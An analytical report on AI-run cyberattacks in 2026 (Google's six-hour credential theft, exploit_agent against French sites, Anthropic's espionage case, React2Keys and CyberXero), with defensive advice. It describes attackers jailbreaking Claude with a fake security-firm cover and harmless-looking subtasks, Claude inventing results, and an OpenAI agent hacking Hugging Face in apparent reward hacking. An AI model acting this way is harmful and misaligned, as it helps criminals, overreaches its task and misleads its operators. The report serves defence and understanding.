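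Google's reported findings don't explain the interest in France. The operators may have had a buyer for access to French sites, or may have started with a list of them. Google found one server, and its contents show what the operators had stored there by then. They could have attacked sites in other countries from other machines.

Only one part of Google's November report has a connection to France. Otto writes that Google saw attackers use CAIRN and PentAGI, two open-source attack frameworks, against an aerospace organisation in the United States and organisations across Asia. A China-linked group was building its own framework, probably for espionage. The Jerusalem Post describes the Russian-speaking hackers, then "multiple threat actors" who abused open-source tools, then the Russian-speaking hackers again, so readers could easily mistake them all for one group.

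### The Russian-language comments

There is less evidence about the operators. Google found comments in Russian in the code, including instructions in a settings file to put the API keys for "auto-exploitation" in that file and not in a chat. Google did not name a group or a state.

Programmers write comments for people working on the code, often in the language they find easiest. Whoever wrote these comments, or the person they were for, probably read Russian. The attackers could have added them to mislead investigators, but a practical instruction about where to enter a key looks more like something the operators needed.

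An AI model may have written the note. Coding assistants often warn people not to paste secret keys into a conversation, and they usually reply in the language the user writes in. If that happened here, the comments would still suggest a Russian-speaking user, but they would be weak evidence of how that person programs.

Russian speakers live in many countries, including Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany, so the language doesn't show where the operators were. It is even weaker evidence that they worked for the Russian government. The operators might also have got the tool from somebody else.

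Several outlets kept the distinction between Russian-speaking and Russian. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), the Russian newspaper's summary of the news site's account, has "Russian-speaking hackers" in its headline. Bayard thinks the criminals may come from Russia but adds that Google does not attribute the operation to anyone. Other headlines lost the distinction. Stevenson's (2026) headline, *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, replaces the language with a nationality. *Primul atac cibernetic realizat complet automatizat cu ajutorul AI, raportat de Google* (2026), from the Moldovan broadcaster PRO TV Chișinău, has "Russian-speaking hackers" in its first sentence, but its headline refers to suspicions pointing towards Russia.

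France had formally accused Russia over a different operation four months earlier. *Opération Turla* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the French government and the European Union jointly blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, for more than a decade of spying on French military, diplomatic and judicial interests. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, was among the bodies that published a document setting out the case. Nobody has published anything comparable about exploit_agent, for which the public evidence of Russian involvement is a few comments in a program's code.

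### The response in France

The French articles on exploit_agent don't name any French organisation as a confirmed victim or report any statement from ANSSI. The agency may have warned website owners privately, if Google gave it their names. A media company or school could also have repaired its site without learning that an AI tool was involved.

Lazzaroni cites ANSSI figures on other cyber incidents, which affected 25 of France's 30 regional education authorities between July and September 2026. Lazzaroni also mentions the theft of 22 million French people's identity data from Maileva, a mailing service owned by the La Poste group. Lazzaroni warns that nothing shows that the attackers used AI agents in either case, though readers could easily connect the education incidents with exploit_agent because its operators were interested in French education sites.

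No account connects the education incidents to the six-hour campaign. They began just after the quarter in which that theft took place, and stolen credentials often lead to later break-ins. But thieves steal credentials in so many other ways that the timing is very weak evidence of a link.

### How the two operations became confused

The six-hour campaign was in the news for more than two months before exploit_agent appeared. Google published its report on 8 September, and CyberInsider covered it the same day. EconoTimes covered it again on 16 October and gave the report's original date, but named no country for the attacker or the victims.

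Google published the report on exploit_agent on 16 November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) covered it that day, as did Otto and Politico. PRO TV Chișinău was relaying Politico's account by that evening.

IBTimes UK ran the six-hour campaign as news at 5:40 the next morning, London time, exactly ten weeks after Google had published its account. The headline and subheading don't date the theft or mention France or Russian speakers. The article's keywords include PROMPTSTEAL, malware that GTIG had described a year earlier, so the writer probably drew on several older Google reports.

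Many more articles about exploit_agent came out later on 17 November, including those by Markovic, Bayard and Lazzaroni. Anyone who looked for news of Google and AI hacking that day could find two stories about AI agents attacking many targets with almost no human help, and it would have been natural to combine them. One mentioned thousands of stolen logins but no country, while the other mentioned French websites and Russian speakers but gave no total for what the attackers had stolen.

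The security industry's vocabulary made this easier. In September CyberInsider wrote that the attacker in the six-hour theft had used a "multi-agent framework". In November *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) used the same term in its summary. Google also published both cases under the series title *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

The confusion seems to come mostly from the timing of these articles, and less from any outlet's claim that the six-hour attacker hit France. Otto, Kommersant, The Jerusalem Post and Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* describe exploit_agent without mentioning the six-hour campaign. Markovic covered the two operations in separate articles. SiliconANGLE, which published Riley's article, had covered the six-hour campaign separately in September.

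It is unclear whether the November report retells the six-hour campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group opens the report by describing attackers' move from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks, and links to the September report there. The link shows that Google considers the reports part of one story. If the campaign does come up again later in the November report, that could explain why IBTimes UK returned to it when it did. Otto's and Kommersant's summaries don't mention the campaign, which suggests that it wasn't one of the report's main new findings.

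Some outlets also brought up technical outages. The line under Stevenson's headline mentions a series of them in the United States, and The Jerusalem Post quotes Gil Messing, chief of staff at the security company Check Point, who suspects that attackers caused some recent outages in the United States and Europe. Neither his quoted remarks nor the accounts of Google's findings link those outages to exploit_agent.

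The details also changed in retelling. Leclerc's 3 December article credits the French site Les Numériques, which had described an AI "lâchée" by hackers. The word can mean "let loose" or "dropped", and the first meaning fits an AI that attacks websites. In Leclerc's headline, the AI is "abandonnée" (abandoned), although Google described a tool that its operators had built to attack and carelessly left exposed.

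The same people could in principle have run both operations, since Google has named nobody in either case. Nothing published points to that, however, and the known facts differ in most respects:

| | Six-hour campaign | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Second quarter of 2026; Google published it on 8 September | Google found it in the quarter before its report of 16 November; the dates of the attacks are unknown |
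| Method | AI agents in a hijacked cloud account scanned outside systems and collected credentials | AI agents compared software before and after security fixes, then wrote and ran exploits |
| Goal | Mass theft of credentials, probably for money | Breaking into websites without the latest fixes; the purpose after that is unclear |
| Targets | Unnamed third parties, with no country given | Unnamed websites, especially French media, entertainment and education sites |
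| Suspected operators | An unnamed attacker with a suspected financial motive | Unnamed Russian speakers, with no link to a known group or state |

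## How much did the AI do without people?

The AI carried out most of the six-hour campaign once it was running, but a person decided to steal the credentials, gave the AI its instructions and probably broke into the cloud account. "Minimal human involvement" is therefore a fairly accurate description of the hours of scanning, but a poor one of the whole crime.

The phrase comes from the AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, which applies it to a group of attacks. Descriptions of this theft alone are mostly more careful. CyberInsider writes that the agents worked "without requiring continuous human input", and Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, describes agents that keep operating with "limited human input". Both descriptions would fit even if the attacker had checked on the agents every half hour and corrected them. IBTimes UK's "almost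 no human intervention" is a stronger claim, but no account of the theft gives the number of times the attacker intervened.

### The work, stage by stage

| Stage | Done by | Basis in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | A person | The attacker supplied the prompt and instructions; nobody has reported who picked the systems to scan |
| Gaining the foothold | Unknown, probably a person | Most accounts put the break-in before the attacker set up the agents; ITPro's opening sentence credits the agents with it |
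| Writing the instructions | Unknown | The attacker had the playbooks ready, but could have written them, bought them or had a chatbot draft them |
| Building the tools | A person and the AI | The attacker used a coding chatbot to build the system; the split between them is unknown |
| Scanning and harvesting | The AI | The agents managed the scans, following the playbooks |
| Fixing errors | The AI | SiliconANGLE says this ran without an operator |
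| Hiding traffic | The AI, with help from the break-in | The agents changed addresses; the hijacked cloud account provided addresses that looked legitimate |
| Using the loot | Unknown | No account describes a sale or later use |

The AI's share of the work depends heavily on how one measures it. If the agents took 10,000 steps and the attacker made ten decisions, for example, the attacker would have done about 0.1% of the work by count. But one of those decisions was to commit the theft, and without it the agents would not have taken any of their steps.

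The playbooks make the AI's share of the work even harder to estimate. eSecurity Planet describes attackers giving agents objectives and access to tools, but objectives can be broad or specific. If the playbooks included instructions for each common failure, the agents were mostly carrying out decisions someone had already made, whereas instructions little more detailed than "collect credentials" would have left many more decisions to the agents. SiliconANGLE says the playbooks were "driving" the scanning and harvesting, which suggests fairly detailed instructions. In that case, people had done some of the work before the six hours began.

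### Google's statements in September and November

SiliconANGLE's September article seems to contradict itself. Like The Hacker News, it calls the attacker's system an "autonomous framework", but it also reports that GTIG had not seen "fully autonomous attack pipelines" used against real targets. In November, GTIG said that attackers had for the first time used AI tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no human in the loop.

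The November claim differs from the September statement partly because it is newer. Riley compares the two and writes that the situation "changed over the past quarter", when Google found exploit_agent. But the dates don't explain how the system in the six-hour campaign could be autonomous in September without being fully autonomous.

In the weak sense of "autonomous", a system chooses its own next step while it works, even if a person set it up and started it. The agents in the six-hour campaign meet this definition because they handled errors without waiting for a person. In the strong sense, a fully autonomous attack pipeline would carry out an attack from beginning to end on its own. The campaign doesn't meet that definition if a person gained the foothold and set up the agents. Under these two definitions, both of the September statements are true.

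CyberInsider reports GTIG's denial more narrowly, as covering only pipelines that find and exploit zero-days from start to finish. This is probably closer to what Google wrote, since a journalist shortening the sentence could easily drop the mention of zero-days but would be unlikely to invent it. The narrower denial wouldn't apply to the six-hour campaign, however independently its agents worked, because they probably used known weaknesses.

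The November report is also consistent with the narrower denial, because exploit_agent works from security fixes and so doesn't need zero-days. The reversal that Riley describes therefore depends on the broader denial. "Discovery" here means that the tool worked out a flaw somebody else had already found.

In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, said the November case was the first GTIG had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. Her description doesn't cover choosing the targets, setting up the tool or using whatever it steals. Otto goes further, opening with a description of an attack with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion".

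People did some of the work in exploit_agent's case, since someone had to install the tool and enter the API keys. According to Markovic, a comment in the settings file calls the system a "pilot", which may mean the operators still considered it a trial. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described it more cautiously to Information Age, as a system "set up" to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person directing each step.

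Costello's wording also fits the public evidence better. The server held victims' data and password-guessing scripts, so some of the data could have come from break-ins that used those scripts. Google may have logs that connect particular thefts to the automated exploits, but the published accounts don't describe any.

### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported a similar division of work a year earlier. In mid-September 2025 it detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to do much of the hacking. It made the campaign public that November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had tried to get into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

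Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each attack. People chose the targets and built the framework that ran Claude. Claude then explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to get further in, and the final choice of what to take.

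In both this operation and the six-hour campaign, people appear to have chosen the goal and set up the system. Anthropic said people also approved the main steps while its operation was running, but no account of the six-hour campaign mentions such approvals. This may be because the credential theft was simpler. A thief scanning thousands of servers loses very little if one of them blocks the scan, while a careless move inside a ministry's network could lose a spy months of work.

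The difference may also come from what the investigators could see. Anthropic ran the model, so it had the operators' messages and could count how often they intervened. Mandiant investigated from the victim's side, and Google has published no percentage or number of decisions to compare with Anthropic's.

Claude also invented some of its results. Some credentials it reported obtaining didn't work, and some of the secret discoveries it reported were publicly available information. The operators had to check its findings, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a lot since September 2025, so the problem may have been smaller by the second quarter of 2026. False results also matter less in a mass theft, because the thief can test each credential automatically and discard the ones that fail.

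Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders can search for in their records. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing defences could detect them. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group, a security company, didn't believe that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refused or frustrated everyone else.

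Anthropic partly answers Tentler in its report. The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company, and they split the job into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic also corrected its announcement a day after publication, because it had greatly overstated how fast Claude sent requests. But the report gave outsiders no indicators to check. This weakens the 80 to 90 percent figure most, since only Anthropic had the messages behind it and the result depends on how one counts the work. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is compatible with the figure, because an AI can do most of the work in an unoriginal attack.

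### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Otto says the incident has caused growing concern about autonomous systems and that it did not appear to have specific targets.

The Hugging Face breach differs from the other two cases at the first stage, choosing a victim. In the six-hour campaign and the espionage case, people wanted to break into other people's systems and used AI to do it. Otto's description suggests that nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a victim. The agent also gained the foothold, which a person probably did in the six-hour campaign. At these two stages, the Hugging Face breach is the most autonomous of the three.

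Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* similarly distinguishes human hackers who use AI from "mindless, reward-hacking bots", a reference to hacks by OpenAI's agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers didn't intend. An agent that does this may break into a system because doing so helps with its task, even though nobody asked it to.

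People were still responsible for the agent, since OpenAI built it. CyberScoop also reports that California has sued OpenAI over its agents' "summer hacking spree". The comparison shows that how closely people direct an agent is a separate question from whether they have a criminal purpose. The attacker in the six-hour theft may have directed the agents very closely, but either way somebody planned the crime.

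### Which attack was the first?

Anthropic and Google have both claimed firsts, but for different things, so the claims are compatible. In November 2025 Anthropic said it believed it had documented the first large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. That wording allows for the operators' four to six decisions. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, a claim that didn't depend on the AI acting alone. Google's November claim is about AI getting from a security fix to a break-in unattended.

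Headlines tend to omit these limits. The Jerusalem Post's headline refers to the "first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack". That would be wrong if "autonomous" is meant in its weak sense, because the six-hour campaign happened months earlier. If the word means that no person started the attack, exploit_agent doesn't qualify, and the Hugging Face breach is a better candidate.

In September press accounts, Google didn't present the six-hour campaign as the first autonomous attack. Mitchell wrote that month that advanced attackers were "starting to incorporate" agentic AI. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant summarized the September finding similarly, writing that some adversaries had been "beginning to transition" to agentic workflows.

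### A change in kind or only in speed?

Google's November statement that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" supports the view that only the speed and scale have changed. Google cited the use of stolen credentials and attacks on unpatched systems as examples. On this view, a team of thieves could have carried out the six-hour attack over a longer period, and any fix that would have stopped them would also have stopped the agents.

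The tools' limits support this view too. Markovic reports that the open-source attack frameworks now in use can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities. GTIG says that they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. A skilled intruder who wants to stay hidden for a year would gain little from them now, although Google expects them to become stealthier and more sophisticated.

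Vanderlee takes the opposite view. She told Information Age that agents now explore several attack paths and troubleshoot errors by themselves, and that the acceleration "fundamentally alters traditional intrusion dynamics". She called the use of language models in real attacks a "critical inflection point for defenders". Google's strongest wording, a "paradigm shift" towards intrusions at "machine speed", is still partly about speed.

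An attack that uses no new techniques can still defeat a defence if it is fast enough. Many organisations rely on a person to notice an alert, investigate it and shut the intruder out. This defence fails completely if the theft is over before that person has read the alert. Hultquist makes a similar argument when he warns that criminals will favour attacks "faster than we can respond to".

AI may also change how many people can carry out an attack. Costello thinks well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations, but he says AI lowers the cost of work for which smaller criminal groups might once have needed a specialist. The six-hour campaign would be a good example of this if its attacker couldn't have built the system without help. But nobody has published anything about the attacker's skills, and an expert who wanted to save time could equally have produced the playbooks.

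The argument that this theft differed in kind from earlier automated attacks rests mostly on reports that the agents resolved errors in real time. The reports don't describe any of those errors, so it is unclear whether the agents were restarting crashed programs, which an ordinary script can do, or rewriting tools to handle unexpected server responses, which used to take a programmer.

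## How do its speed and scale compare with other attacks?

The six-hour campaign was fast, but other attackers have worked at similar speeds, and at least one has probably stolen many more credentials. Thieves using ordinary scripts have stolen from hundreds of servers in a day. Google's account is unusual because the six hours include the time the attacker spent building the tools.

### React2Keys

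The closest large comparison is a credential theft from November 2026. In *React2Keys*, published on 30 November, the security company CloudSEK counts more than 50,000 stolen credentials and over 19,000 victim servers, which belong to at least 400 organisations. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run from 9 to 19 November.

CloudSEK's researchers got into the attacker's infrastructure and recovered a toolkit of more than 900,000 files and a 1.9-million-line log of the stolen data. The log is good evidence of what the attacker took, but it may list the same password many times, so the total depends on how CloudSEK handled repeats. Nobody else seems to have counted the stolen credentials. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, attributes the total to CloudSEK, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign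 stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, repeats the same numbers.

The attacker broke in through React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used set of tools for building websites. The flaw lets an outsider run code on a server without logging in, and it had been publicly known for about a year.

IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the attacker's software found targets by checking six public registers of new website certificates every three minutes. Websites need these certificates to offer encrypted connections, so the software could reach a new site within minutes of its launch. After copying a server's secrets, it estimated each one's value and tested the most valuable first. It also ran more scanners on stolen cloud accounts, so the victims paid for some of the campaign's growth.

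The AI's role is harder to establish. Faisal (2026), in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations*, writes that AI tools tested, ranked and sorted the secrets without human involvement. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, also says the attackers used AI services for the testing and ranking. But IntelFusions describes the same work without mentioning AI. Its account presents AI mostly as a service the attacker stole access to. It says the attacker tested stolen keys with about ten AI providers and ran requests on victims' Claude subscriptions. Some retellings may have confused testing AI keys with using AI to test keys.

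In his last paragraph, Faisal also credits AI with finding and breaking into the servers. That seems doubtful, because a simple script can check a register every three minutes and try the same attack on each new site.

### CyberXero

CyberXero is a codename for a Russian-speaking criminal or group that breaks into systems to sell access to them. The security company SOCRadar described the operation in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026), SOCRadar found it through a publicly accessible online folder containing the attacker's working files, including logs of AI sessions. Nothing published connects CyberXero with exploit_agent, though both cases involve Russian speakers who attacked WordPress sites.

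CyberXero ran two campaigns at once. The first was automated and attacked WordPress sites and online shops around the world. In one run, it scanned 4,708 targets and got into the administration panels of 429, or about 9%. It then installed 32 web shells in 61 seconds. The second was manual and targeted Ukrainian energy companies and other critical infrastructure.

SOCRadar also counted more than 628,000 stolen records about Ukrainian individuals, taken from four organisations. The records probably came from the manual campaign, which targeted Ukraine. *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (Paganini, 2026) makes the theft sound more automated than it was. The attacker did run 51 specialised agents through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Their jobs included scanning, exploring targets and work after a break-in, so they may well have helped in Ukraine. But SOCRadar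 calls the Ukrainian campaign "curated" and "manual", which suggests a person directed it closely.

The 628,000 records are a poor measure of the six-hour campaign's size. They average about 157,000 per organisation, and a thief can copy that many from one customer database.

### Comparing the rates

"Thousands" of credentials presumably means at least 2,000. Stealing 2,000 in six hours is about 333 an hour, and stealing 9,000 would be 1,500 an hour. React2Keys took about 50,000 in ten days, which is about 208 an hour.

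The six-hour campaign therefore stole credentials at a higher average rate. It needed only 1,250 to match React2Keys's average, and "thousands" ordinarily means at least 2,000. But React2Keys ran for 40 times as long, and nobody has published its hourly totals. If one six-hour stretch was 60% busier than average, its attacker also took 2,000 credentials in that time.

The two figures also measure different things. ITPro includes planning and building in the six hours, while the ten days of React2Keys seem to cover only the theft. This difference makes the simple average for the six-hour campaign understate how fast its agents stole credentials. For example, if preparation took four hours, the agents collected their 2,000 credentials in two hours, at 1,000 an hour.

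The quality of the credentials could matter more than either rate. Arghire describes the React2Keys attacker as validating and stockpiling "high-value credentials", whereas Google hasn't said how many of the thousands of credentials stolen in the attack it reported worked.

CyberXero shows that a rate from a short burst can be misleading. The attacker installed 32 web shells in 61 seconds, a rate of nearly 1,900 an hour, but had got into only 429 sites in that run and at that pace would have had none left within 14 minutes.

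### Mass theft with ordinary scripts

Attackers were already stealing credentials in bulk with conventional automation. *UAT-10608*, a report by Cisco's security research team, Talos, describes an attacker who also used React2Shell and whose scripts broke into 766 servers within 24 hours. The scripts then searched each server for secrets and sent them to a dashboard, much as Recon did. Once the toolkit had found a vulnerable server, the rest of the process needed no human input. Talos got its data from a copy of the dashboard that the attacker had left without a password. Its report doesn't mention any use of AI to run the theft.

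Talos gives the share of servers that held each type of credential but not the total number of credentials. About 92% held database credentials, 78% held private keys for logging in to other servers, and 26% held keys for Amazon's cloud. Smaller shares held payment keys or GitHub tokens. If each server held only one credential of each type found on it, these five types would add up to 1,649 credentials in a day, or about 69 an hour. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because servers often hold several credentials of the same type.

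The scripts also collected 10,120 files, or about 422 an hour. That is more than the lowest estimate for the six-hour campaign, 333 credentials an hour, so counting the scripts' files instead of their credentials can reverse the order. This doesn't show that the scripts were faster, because a file may hold several credentials or none.

| Case | Count | Time | Average per hour | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
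| Six-hour campaign | "Thousands" of credentials | Under 6 hours, including building the tools | At least 333, if "thousands" means 2,000 or more | Google, which has not published its method |
| React2Keys | More than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers | About 10 days | About 208 credentials; 79 servers | CloudSEK, using the attacker's log |
| CyberXero, one automated run | 429 WordPress administration panels | Unknown | Unknown | SOCRadar, using the attacker's exposed files |
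| UAT-10608 | 766 servers and 10,120 files | 24 hours | About 32 servers; 422 files | Cisco Talos, using the attacker's dashboard |

React2Keys and UAT-10608 are the fairest comparison in the table because both attackers used the same flaw and investigators counted servers in both cases. React2Keys broke into about two and a half times as many servers an hour. AI may have helped, but the extra scanners on stolen cloud accounts and the constant watch for new websites would also have increased the rate, and neither needs a language model.

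### What the AI added

If scripts could already steal from hundreds of servers a day, the attacker in the six-hour campaign didn't need agents just to steal quickly. The agents probably helped mainly by making the tools faster to build and repair.

Talos's 24-hour figure leaves out the time spent building the attacker's tools. The dashboard was labelled version 3, so somebody had already improved it before the theft Talos describes. Google's six hours include building the tools, so the campaign it describes may have been much faster than the others when that time is counted. This is uncertain because nobody has published how long the other attackers spent on their tools, and the six-hour attacker also had playbooks ready beforehand.

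The DFIR Report has more direct evidence of AI making repairs. The operator it describes, who also used React2Shell, had Claude Code read the scanner's code, work out why it was missing targets and review performance test results. Claude Code also documented the project well enough for the operator to rebuild parts of it.

But the same case shows that attackers with AI tools don't always finish within hours. The operator's online storage dates back to September 2025, and the stolen files investigators recovered from it are from April 2026. The operator may have spent some of those months stealing rather than developing the system, so they are only a rough guide to how long it took to build.

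The attacker Talos studied may also have had help from AI. Talos could examine the scripts and the stolen data, but these wouldn't necessarily show whether a chatbot had written the code, since a script runs the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. "Conventional" therefore describes only how the theft ran, and AI could still have saved the attacker time in writing the scripts.

The number of weak targets can also matter more than the tools. The React2Keys attacker had a program for attacking WordPress sites through two flaws that CyberXero also used. According to IntelFusions, it found only 4 vulnerable sites among the 2,939 it scanned, or about 0.1%, compared with 9% for CyberXero. That gap is more than sixtyfold, much larger than any difference in speed between the scripts and the agents in these cases. The attackers may have chosen their targets differently, CyberXero had at least one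 other flaw to use, and some owners had probably updated their sites by November.

### Will criminals choose the fastest attacks?

Hultquist told The Hacker News that agents will create "a scaled, faster adversary" and that criminals will gravitate to attacks that defenders can't respond to in time. This is plausible because a thief who finishes before anyone reacts keeps everything they stole.

The UAT-10608 case supports part of this. It shows that fast mass theft appeals to criminals, but the attacker seems to have used scripts. If so, agents would let people who couldn't previously build the tools commit a kind of theft that already exists.

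The React2Keys campaign lasted ten days, compared with under six hours for the theft Google reported, but each server's owner had much less than ten days to react. The attacker could find a new site within minutes, and copying a few files of secrets takes very little time.

Speed matters more to everyone who hasn't been hit yet. In ten days, investigators can trace the scanners, warn other companies and ask cloud providers to close accounts, but they can do very little of this in six hours. Yet the React2Keys attacker apparently carried on for the full ten days, and CloudSEK published its findings 11 days after the main run ended. The attacker also left a key on the servers to get back in later, so the plan didn't depend on finishing before anyone noticed.

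CyberXero fits Hultquist's argument least well. The attacker hit ordinary websites quickly but worked by hand on the Ukrainian energy companies, which were probably more valuable targets. The operator in The DFIR Report's case did much the same, breaking in wherever possible and then spending more effort on financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies. Both seem to have used fast attacks to find victims worth more of their time. Hultquist is probably right about bulk theft of credentials, which lose their value once the owners replace them, but criminals have good reasons to work slowly on a valuable target.

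These cases may also make quick thefts look rarer than they are. Investigators learned about React2Keys, CyberXero and UAT-10608 from the attackers' own systems, and attackers who keep such systems running for days or months have more time to expose them by mistake. A thief who finished within a few hours and then deleted everything might never appear in a report.

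## What can defenders do against a theft that takes under six hours?

Defenders have to do most of their work before such a theft begins, because organisations usually take far longer than six hours to notice an intruder. They can fix exposed systems, remove secrets from them and issue keys that expire quickly. Once a theft has started, automatic responses are more likely than people to stop it in time.

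### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Dwell time is the period between an intruder's entry and the first detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a global median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier. That median is 56 times as long as the six-hour campaign.

The comparison is inexact because dwell time starts at the break-in, while the campaign's six hours started some time after it. Patient attackers also raise the overall median. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Mandiant attributes much of the rise to intruders who hide for long periods, often in network-edge equipment that typically lacks monitoring. The figures therefore don't show that companies have become slower at noticing fast-moving thieves. But even a company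 that detected intruders ten times faster than the median would need about 34 hours.

The break-in itself can also be fast. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes attacks by a China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, which used the open-source attack tool ARTEX. In several of these attacks, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, the group had privileged access to its cloud.

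Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, they first learned of it from an outside source, and such a warning is unlikely to arrive within six hours.

Kutscher also reports that the median time criminals take to hand access to a second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The handoff is faster because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. If a security team leaves a minor malware alert until the next morning, a more dangerous group may have been inside all night.

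### Closing the foothold

Nobody has published how the attacker got into the host's cloud account, so we can't say which defence would have kept them out. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, attackers most often got in by exploiting a flaw (32%), followed by deceiving someone over the phone (11%) and using access gained earlier by another intruder (10%).

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, that doesn't work on a fake login page. It would help if the attacker had tricked an employee, but not if they had found an API key, which needs no second proof.

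The better protection for keys is to limit what each one can do. CISA advises giving every account and program only the permissions it needs. A stolen key that could read one storage folder but couldn't start a machine would have been little help in running the six-hour campaign.

### Repairing exposed systems and removing their secrets

The third parties had no control over the host's cloud account, but they could have made their own servers harder to steal from, starting by installing updates promptly.

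Updating software still helps, because attackers keep using a flaw long after its discovery. The React2Keys thief was still stealing from servers through a flaw that had been public for about a year. But no update can protect the first victims of a zero-day. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning attackers typically start a week before the fix comes out. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

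Companies can't fix everything at once. CISA advises starting with the riskiest flaws, and taking a system offline or adding other protections if an update has to wait. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning dated 5 December, adds that AI-run attacks quickly combine several minor mistakes to gain control. It recommends fixing flaws that could lead attackers to important systems, instead of working down a general list of severity scores. A settings file that outsiders can read may look like a minor fault even if it contains the customer database's password.

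Forgotten systems deserve particular attention. The FBI warned in an earlier alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. Its users had also found administrators' passwords in code that websites send to every visitor's browser. A software update won't fix this. The owner has to remove the password from the code and then change it, because anyone could already have copied it.

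Many companies keep secrets in a separate, guarded store, and their programs request each one when they need it. This limits the damage because a thief who can only read files on the server finds nothing useful, but one who can run programs there may be able to request the secrets too.

### Watching the cloud account

The host organisation had the best view of the six-hour campaign because all the scanning came from its machines. CISA advises companies to look for sudden bursts of activity and for outgoing traffic that doesn't fit a system's normal work. A shop's web server, for example, may normally contact a database and a payment service. If it starts contacting thousands of unfamiliar servers, it is probably scanning them.

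Cloud accounts also record changes to their machines. The FBI's November alert describes attackers who started new machines with powerful permissions and reserved new public addresses. The agents in the six-hour campaign kept changing addresses, which may have left similar records, depending on how they did it.

An alert on every new machine works well for a company that starts two a month, but a company that starts hundreds a day would soon ignore it. A fixed limit on new machines may suit the second company better, because it takes effect even if nobody is watching. The limit would not have stopped an attacker who could do the whole job on machines already running.

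Lists of bad addresses are less useful. The FBI published many addresses with its December warning but advised readers to check them before blocking any, because cloud providers reassign addresses and one that an attacker used may now belong to someone harmless. The addresses used in the six-hour campaign belonged to a victim all along.

CISA also recommends copying logs to a separate system where an intruder can't alter them, and Kutscher advises keeping them well beyond the usual 90 days. Both measures help a company work out what happened if a thief uses its stolen key months later, but neither stops a theft.

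### Cancelling credentials automatically

A company can revoke a stolen key so that the service stops accepting it. The FBI recommends setting up systems to revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. CISA's advice leaves more to people, telling organisations to prepare for an incident by choosing who may carry out containment measures and by approving and testing those measures.

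CISA's approach is safer when the alarm is false. Revoking a shop's payment key by mistake stops its sales, and an attacker who learned what triggers automatic revocation could cause an outage on purpose. But waiting for an authorised person could use up much of the six hours, especially at night. A company could reasonably use a simple rule, without any AI, to revoke keys automatically if it can replace them within minutes and require a person's approval for the few whose revocation would stop the business.

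A stolen key can be revoked only if somebody knows about the theft, and the third parties in the six-hour campaign may have seen no more than a few odd requests. A key that expires automatically will stop working even if nobody notices it was stolen.

### Keys that expire

In its December warning, the FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. A made-up example shows how much the lifetime matters. Suppose thieves steal 3,000 keys evenly over six hours, each at a random point in its life, and first use them at the end.

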